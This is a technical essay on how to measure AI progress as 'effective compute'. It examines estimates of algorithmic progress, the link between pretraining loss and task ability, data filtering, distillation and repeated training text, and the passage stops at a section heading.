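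The choice of reference also changes the measured gap between two models. Take two modern transformers trained with the same recipe, one with ten times the compute of the other. An LSTM improves more slowly with compute, so it would need about 24 times more compute to make the same improvement. The gap is therefore a factor of 10 in transformer FLOP and about 24 in LSTM FLOP, and both figures are correct.

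This is a problem for forecasts measured in "2020-FLOP", such as Cotra's. In 2020 the field was adopting Kaplan's advice, which falls further from optimal as budgets grow. Anyone converting a future training run into 2020-FLOP has to decide whether the methods of 2020 include that mistake. If they do, the conversion factor changes with the budget, and a forecaster who treats it as constant will misjudge how much compute separates two levels of capability.

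### Did growing budgets shape the methods?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency doesn't fit this history, but they suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work at that scale, and enough compute to test them. If compute budgets had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. If so, past scale dependence partly reflects what developers were looking for, and it doesn't prove that better algorithms always depend on more compute.

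The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach's team found progress of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, against 2.5-fold at the frontier. The GPT-2 result is some evidence that progress on a fixed, modest target can be as fast as at the frontier when people work hard on it. The comparison is loose because training time also falls when chips get faster or programmers use them better.

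The reply makes rapid progress at fixed compute more plausible, but it doesn't show that an algorithmic improvement is worth a fixed multiple of compute. A method that developers chose for its performance in large runs is still worth a different multiple in small ones. If developers began choosing methods for small runs, past rates of progress would be a poor guide to the gains at any scale.

Forethought discusses what scale dependence would mean for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from growing training runs, a cap alone would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The opposite policy, letting runs grow while trying to restrict algorithms, would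 be harder to carry out, because in a large enough run even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

### What the published rates measure

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho collects estimates of how quickly software progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. They include results from two papers he led, *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and from work by Aaron Scher (2025) and by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025). A rate of 3 means that reaching the same capability a year later takes a third of the compute.

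| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 (95% intervals across model families) |
| The same paper, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 (spread of estimates) |
| The same paper, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
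| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |

Over five years, a rate of 3 times per year compounds to a factor of 243, and a rate of 20 times per year to a factor of 3.2 million. The second is about 13,000 times the first, which is more than the increase in effective compute between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them in Davidson's forecast.

Some of the disagreement is noise. One common method chooses a level of capability, finds the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fits a trend line to the results. Few models are available at each level, and companies often keep their training compute secret. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models alone would imply that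 the compute needed falls by a factor of about 244 million a year.

The other common method is a regression, which fits a formula linking capability to compute and release date. Whitfill criticised its assumption that every developer has equally good software on any given date. Some developers have better methods and data, and a developer's methods may influence how much compute it uses. If so, the regression attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods, or the reverse. Ho, whose paper Whitfill was criticising, calls the criticism potentially devastating and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

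These estimates measure different things, so better data would not make them all agree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only pretraining, while the later estimates include some post-training. Ho puts the rate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker at 3 and describes it as mostly pretraining, while Cunningham and colleagues put the same rate at 3.5 and describe it as covering every stage.

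Estimates also differ in whether they include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can allow developers to reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that it doesn't let a developer with the largest budget reach a higher level than before. A rate of improvement that includes distillation may therefore be right for predicting how soon competitors will catch up, but too high for predicting how much the most capable models will improve.

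None of the rates in the table distinguishes between the invention of new methods and the growing value of old ones in larger runs. Ho found the high rates hard to reconcile with the known inventions. At his best guess of a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs aren't very different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that relies largely on the work of Gundlach's team, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, have contributed perhaps a factor of 10.

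Scale dependence could account for part of what is missing, but only while training runs keep growing. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

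## Whether equal training loss means equal ability

If a model's pretraining loss determines what it can do, a forecaster can still predict capability from effective compute alone, even if a better method helps more in a large training run than in a small one. A new architecture, a larger model and more text would then be interchangeable whenever they lowered the loss by the same amount, and effective compute would only have to predict the loss.

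### From compute to loss to task scores

The argument has two steps: compute predicts loss, and loss predicts task scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, put both into formulas. They trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. For the first step, they rewrote the Chinchilla formula to cover developers who train a small model on more text than the best split calls for. If M is the number of tokens per parameter,

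L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

E is still the lowest possible loss, and a, b and η are fitted constants. The part in brackets is smallest at the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For the second step, they fitted a curve to the average error rate across tasks:

error = ε − k × e^(−gL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and g set how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs that together took about a twentieth of that model's compute. Errors on individual tasks were harder to predict.

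Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the second step more directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training on 12 sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and these largely fell on that curve too.

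On four of the 12 task sets, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du and colleagues redefined emergence in terms of loss. On the two exams, they found the same threshold when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the right answer, so right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't explain the threshold.

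A common threshold across subjects, languages and model sizes is strong evidence that ability depends on a single number. The jump is consistent with the exact claim, which allows each task to have its own curve. But it makes forecasting harder, because scores at a loss of 2.5 can't be used to predict scores at 2.1.

### How often loss gives a usable forecast

Gadre's team chose their 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping a task only if a model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance on it by at least 10 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The trend on the same task could also differ between sets of experiments. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice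 test, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved steadily in those of another team, which used more answer choices.

The 39% is mostly a reason to be cautious about extrapolation. Scores on a task can rise and then fall and still depend on loss alone, as long as all models with the same loss get the same score. Forecasters may do better to predict accuracy directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that this worked better than predicting a loss measure first and then accuracy from it, because errors in the first step grew in the second.

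### Models with equal loss and unequal results

Du and colleagues explain why pretraining loss need not determine task scores. The loss is an average over every token in the training text, whereas a task score depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer to a particular question. Two models with the same average loss can make their mistakes on different tokens.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models that had almost the same loss but different abilities. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was close to that minimum. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal representation of the text. At almost the same loss, larger models did better, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the dataset.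 Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling also helped. A model trained to transfer badly reached a loss of 3.206 and scored 83.1% on one task, while a normal model reached 3.204 and scored 89.9%. A lookup table of the exact probabilities, which by construction has the lowest possible loss, scored only 71.2%.

Liu's team found that the better models were in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. But the datasets were simplified, and the team says that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text currently takes too much compute.

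Three papers from 2026 find similar gaps in ordinary language models. *Nexus* reports that changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, improved task results but left the loss nearly the same in models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models that differ only in how strongly training pulls their parameters towards zero. The setting with the lowest loss did not always give the best results on downstream tasks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, a new design for very deep models beat the standard one on tasks despite a slightly higher training loss.

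Small models are poorly suited to testing whether equal loss means equal ability. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two optimizers produced models whose losses differed by 0.017 but whose average scores on seven tasks were nearly the same, at 41.7% and 42.0%. The models had only 130 million parameters, and models of that size do little better than chance on several of these tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that models with lower loss were generally more accurate, but ranking eight small models by loss did not give their order by accuracy.

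Mixture-of-experts models are another possible exception. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss and task error were closely related regardless of the share of experts left idle for each token, but on some tasks models with more idle experts did worse than others with the same loss. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that errors on factual questions tracked loss, while errors on reasoning tasks also depended on the share of idle experts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* suggests that models with more idle experts may do worse because they use less compute per token at inference. If so, these results don't refute the exact claim, which compares systems with the same inference compute.

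### Knowledge and code prefer different splits

If equal training loss means equal ability, the best split of compute between parameters and text should be the same for every skill. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and evaluated them on 19 datasets of factual questions and code, with code standing in for reasoning. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code.

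The difference could have come from the training text, which was about 58% factual documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues varied these shares at the smallest compute budget. Adding more code raised the best model size for code, but factual questions still needed more parameters than code did when the shares of relevant text were equal. The researchers attribute this to facts being harder to compress than code.

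This violates weak separability, because the rate at which parameters can replace text differs between the two skills. If a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for longer have the same overall loss, the large one should be better on facts and the small one on code. But Du's team saw one curve for all sizes. The two results are compatible if the effect is small, as it probably is near the best split between parameters and text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, making a model 50% larger than the best size for its compute budget raises the removable loss by only about 1%, which is equivalent to losing 6% of the compute. In Roberts's experiments, changing the validation text moved the best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. The effect could be larger for models far from the best split.

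### Better base models that end up worse

Many developers now train far from that split. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long pretraining can do harm that appears only in post-training. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

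Springer's team attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a parameter change of a given size damages what it has learned. They confirmed the pattern in models with 15 to 90 million parameters, both by adding random noise to the parameters and by fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces part of the problem to the usual practice of making smaller parameter adjustments towards the end of pretraining. This leaves the model in a sharper region, unlike the flat ones that Liu's team found helpful, and fine-tuning then causes more forgetting.

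The harm isn't inevitable. Springer and colleagues did not see it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced it by moving gradually from pretraining text to instruction data, or by mixing some pretraining text into fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may also do less harm. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The models that did best after reinforcement learning were generally those most likely beforehand to get at least one right answer in several attempts.

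A model with lower loss is not always more likely to produce good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes an artificial path-finding task in which the loss kept falling in the second half of training while the model became less likely to produce good answers to the rarer kind of problem. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer, so a model with lower loss can be a worse starting point for it.

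### Loss depends on the text

Most of these comparisons keep the pretraining text the same. Comparing losses across different texts is much harder, because some text is easier to predict. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a model with a loss of 2.90 on one collection of web pages and 4.02 on another. If two developers each measure loss on their own data, one may get a lower figure only because its text is easier to predict.

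Loss per token also can't be compared directly between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. A model with a loss of 2.0 per token on the first version and a model with a loss of 2.5 per token on the second have predicted the passage equally well, because each has a total loss of 500. Researchers correct for this by measuring bits per byte, which is 0.72 for both models.

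Using bits per byte doesn't solve the problem of different texts, and neither does testing every model on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, models from the two groups with equal loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. When they measured loss on programming languages instead, the C4 models looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

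Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 saved models to test which choices change the relation between loss and task results. They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a very different design, and also varied the tokenizer, model size, optimizer settings and training text. Only the training text made a large difference. The table gives their results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. The last column is the loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions, so lower is better.

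| Training text | Design | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on text, but their task losses are 4.04 and 4.78. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Changing the model design while keeping the training text fixed moved the average task loss by at most 0.16. These models are small, and a lower loss on the right answer does not always mean more right answers. Some of the models never beat chance on the harder tests.

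Newer work agrees that equal loss means equal ability when models train on the same or nearly the same text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters trained on either repeated text or paraphrases of it, and their results on each task fell on a single curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on equal loss meaning equal ability to draw conclusions about large models from small ones. They make this assumption only for models with the same pretraining data, and expect research on better data to need other methods.

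When the training data is fixed, loss is a good summary of a base model's ability, and a forecaster can reasonably count an architecture that lowers the loss as extra compute. When a developer changes the data, the relationship between loss and ability changes too, and only tests on the relevant tasks can establish how much compute the change was worth.

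## Better training data counted as extra compute

A developer with better text can reach a given test score in a smaller training run, so forecasters usually count better data as extra compute. In small public experiments, better data has saved more compute than better methods have. But the saving depends on the test and the size of the run, and some of it appears only because nobody counts the compute that went into another model.

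### How better data saves compute

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a lot of spam and broken text. A filter scores each document and discards the worst, so less compute goes to text the model learns little from. *DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on its filtered text did about as well as Llama 3 8B on average across 53 language tasks, but took 6.6 times less compute to train. Those two models differ in more than their data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which researchers trained Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens and changed only how they chose the text. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than those trained on a random sample.

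*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects web pages that resemble the practice questions of particular benchmarks. From more than 500 training runs, it estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over the DataComp-LM text and 4.7 over text without this kind of selection.

Developers also choose the mix of training data, such as the shares of code, scientific papers and different languages. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) cites earlier findings that the balance between languages affects results in both English and other languages, and that the age of the text affects question answering.

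Synthetic text is text that a model has written for training, such as exercises with worked solutions. A web page may mention algebra in passing, while every token in a synthetic exercise can be about it.

Distillation also relies on another model. The "student" model learns from the probabilities a "teacher" model gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually came next. Researchers still disagree about why this works so well.

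### Millidge's case for data

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most software progress comes from data. Millidge thinks the usual label, "algorithmic progress", is misleading, because he can name few recent changes in method that made a large difference. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on having the right problems.

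Ho's best example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers its architecture and training set-up practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and knowledge questions. As further evidence that data matters, he notes that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

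The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3's training data was also much larger, so better text can't be the whole explanation. Millidge says he is arguing from experience, not detailed evidence. Ho finds the argument plausible but isn't sure it fits the numbers, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Millidge suggested testing the argument directly by training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

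### Seven years of methods and seven years of data

Dwarkesh Patel, a writer and podcast host, and his co-author Han published a small version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

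Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and searched for the best split between parameters and tokens for each. They judged the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss because the training text varied.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Over six years, these gains average 1.51 times a year from data and 1.24 times a year from the recipe.

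This supports Millidge, at least for small pretraining runs. Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on methods mattered little, since much of it went into keeping very large runs from breaking down. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would hardly benefit from that work, and the largest known pretraining runs are about 50 million times bigger. The results are also sensitive to learning rates and to which recipe and collection represent each year. The experiment left out post-training and did not test how well synthetic text can add to a collection.

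### Why the two gains don't multiply

If data contributes a factor of 12.0 and methods a factor of 3.7, the two together should contribute a factor of about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Even the top of their error range, 1.65 times a year, compounds to about 20 times.

Yet they describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a formula in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores.

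Scores can add up even when compute multipliers don't multiply. To find a multiplier, Patel and Han took the old model's score and found how little compute the improved model needed to match it. The answer depends on how fast the improved model's score falls as its compute shrinks. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Recipe and data | Score at full budget | Points lost for each tenfold cut in compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
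|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 3.5 | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| Old recipe, new data | 46 | 6 | 10 |
| New recipe, new data | 49 | 7.5 | 16 |

The new recipe adds 3 points to the score and the new data adds 6, and together they add 9. With the new data alone, a tenfold cut in compute brings the score back to 40, so the data is equivalent to 10 times as much compute. With both improvements, the score starts 9 points higher and falls by 7.5 for each tenfold cut, so the combined compute gain is 10^(9/7.5), or about 16. Multiplying the separate gains of 4 and 10 would give a compute gain of 40.

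The gains in points also add up at smaller budgets. At a tenth of the compute, the recipe adds 1.5 points, the data adds 3.5, and the two together add 5. Multiplying the two compute multipliers would give the combined multiplier only if all four models lost points at the same rate when compute was cut, so neither improvement could depend on scale.

Different slopes may not fully explain the real shortfall. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, and their formula leaves out 12% of the variance, which comes from noise and from interactions between recipe and data. Whatever the cause, multiplying their two headline figures would overstate the joint gain about threefold. Gundlach's team found a similar overstatement when they multiplied the gains from separate changes to the transformer.

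### Filtering in larger runs

Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found strong evidence for this. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The mildest filter dropped pages with hardly any common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, from DataComp-LM, kept 2.1%.

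The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough training it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters or more. The researchers judged the models mainly by their loss on three other text collections, but scores on standard tests followed roughly the same pattern.

One reason is that a filtered collection runs out sooner, and a model learns less from text it has already seen many times. Large models also seem able to learn from very poor text without it harming their performance. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled into random order, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better in most cases than without them.

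A filter's compute-equivalent gain can therefore be well above 1 in a small run and below 1 in a large one. Real training runs may be far from this crossover, though, because developers have far more text than the experiment used. As Mohri and colleagues enlarged their sample, models trained on unfiltered text needed more training to overtake those trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the tokens. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten through a sample of 10 billion tokens.

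Extending this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. This is a long extrapolation, because the collection is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, post-training or synthetic text, and they think adding synthetic text could push the crossover higher.

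The best filter changes long before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP but the top 30% at 10²³. Developers can preserve some of the benefit by loosening the filter as their compute budgets grow. But the factor of 12.0 that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a poor guide to the same data's value in a frontier run.

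### A different multiplier for each test

The Pile, one of the collections that Patel and Han tested, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents. It did much worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES, which consists of general questions in English. Patents and code probably do little to help a model answer such questions, and Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different multipliers. They extrapolated to estimate the Pile's multiplier, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains much more text.

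The same problem affects loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks pretraining progress by how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal code. It warns that this is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3's general ability because of their training data.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that models trained on text chosen to resemble ten benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on text chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat models trained with the usual filters on the original ten. Better data can therefore improve general ability as well as performance on the tests it was chosen for, but how much it helps varies from test to test.

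Millidge expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but says nobody cares. Even if a defender of effective compute likewise counted only the skills people value, those include both coding and general knowledge, and a dataset that is worth a lot of compute for one may be worth little for the other. The rate at which data replaces compute therefore depends on the task, which violates weak separability.

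### Counting the teacher's compute

Ho gives DistilBERT as an example of distillation. This small language model kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and its own training used 3% of the compute that BERT's had, or about 33 times less. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and including BERT's training raises the total to 103%, which eliminates the saving. If 100 such students shared one teacher, each would account for 4% of BERT's compute (3% for its own training and 1% for its share of BERT's), a 25-fold saving. The multiplier therefore depends on how many students share the teacher, although that number doesn't affect what any of them can do.

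The teacher also has to process the training text. By the usual approximation, training a student with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations. A teacher with ten times as many parameters needs another 20 × N × D to produce its predictions, so the total compute is more than four times what it takes to train the student alone. Developers can reduce the compute per student by storing the predictions and using them for several students.

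In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation saves compute overall. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of training, which was higher for larger students. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training without a teacher reached a loss at least as low as distillation did. Some students also learned less from a better teacher because it was too far ahead of them.

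Distillation does not usually raise the highest capability anyone can reach, but there are limited exceptions. Some of Busbridge's student models outperformed their teachers, and Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of its leading models at the time, from GPT-4.5.

Distillation matters most for companies behind the frontier. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of larger models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on its models' outputs without permission. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given ability, about threefold a year, to distillation.

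Patel sees how quickly competitors catch up as further evidence that data drives progress. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that a competitor can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't learn its architecture or training settings that way. Methods also spread through published research and staff who change jobs, which weakens his argument. Ho also cautions that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers have kept up with American ones.

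## How much compute can replace unique training text

A developer who runs short of good text can train a larger model on what there is, or train on the same text several times. Both use more compute, and both lower the loss up to a point. But a single number can describe a training run only if every shortage of text can be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. The compute needed to make up for a shortage rises steeply as text gets scarcer, and for any given method there is an amount of text below which no amount of compute is enough.

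### The floor under the loss

In the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a larger model shrinks only the size penalty, A/N^α. If a developer has U unique tokens and uses each of them once, so that D = U, the loss can therefore never fall below

floor = E + B/U^β

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a trillion tokens give a data penalty of 0.085 and a loss floor of 1.90. A model with 50 billion parameters, the balanced size for that much text, has a loss of 2.00. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss to 1.95, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.92.

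The formula also gives the amount of compute needed to make up for having less text. The table shows how large a model trained on less text must be to match the loss of that 50-billion-parameter model, still using each token once.

| Unique text (tokens) | Parameters needed | Training compute relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 1 |
| 500 billion | 122 billion | 1.2 |
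| 250 billion | 770 billion | 3.8 |
| 200 billion | 2.5 trillion | 10 |
| 150 billion | 100 trillion | 310 |
| 136 billion or less | no size is enough | no finite amount |

Making up for the loss of the first half of the text takes little extra compute, because the larger model has fewer tokens to process. Going from 200 billion tokens to 150 billion multiplies the compute required by about 30. At 136 billion tokens, the data penalty alone equals the original model's two penalties combined, so no finite amount of compute can make up for the lost text.

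These figures extend the formula far beyond the runs it was based on, and they probably overstate how much compute can replace text. The formula adds the two penalties separately, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the number of passes and other settings for each combination. They found that extra text helped larger models more, which means that extra parameters help less when text is scarce.

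They proposed a formula that ties the two shortages together:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here ρ sets how sharply the main obstacle changes from too few parameters to too little text. When Xu and colleagues fitted the formula without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted the losses of those runs, the typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. Under the new formula, too, adding parameters can lower the loss only so far, to about 3.31 with 100 million tokens and about 2.83 with 400 million.

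### What a repeated token is worth

The standard starting point for repeated text is the work of Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives, to a close approximation,

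D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all the passes together. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its fitted value was 15.39, which means a token loses about 6% of its value with each repeat. While R is small, repeated tokens count almost as much as fresh ones. As R grows, D' approaches U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the unique text.

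For a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Worth in fresh tokens | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 trillion | 1.00 trillion |
| 4 | 3.73 trillion | 0.85 trillion |
| 16 | 10.58 trillion | 0.39 trillion |
| 40 | 15.17 trillion | 0.08 trillion |
| No limit | 16.39 trillion | 0 |

With the model size fixed, training for 40 passes over the same text takes 40 times the compute of one pass and improves the model about as much as one pass over 15 times as much unique text.

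There is good evidence that a few passes over the same text work nearly as well as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to reach the lowest loss they could with 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of filtered web text available in Basque or Punjabi. The best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a balanced single-pass run. That cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute.

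The value for 40 passes is much less certain. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the 2023 results as negligible harm up to four passes, meaningful gains up to about 16 and no gains after 40. In some long runs, including runs of 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. The formula cannot describe this because it lets the value of a repeat fall to zero but not below, so Muennighoff's team left out the runs they could tell had got worse.

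The published results are also noisy. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts 232 combinations of model size, unique text and training length, 214 of which were run only once. In three of the other 18, supposedly identical runs differ in loss by 0.17 to 0.36, about as much as the typical error of the formulas tested on them.

### When another pass does harm

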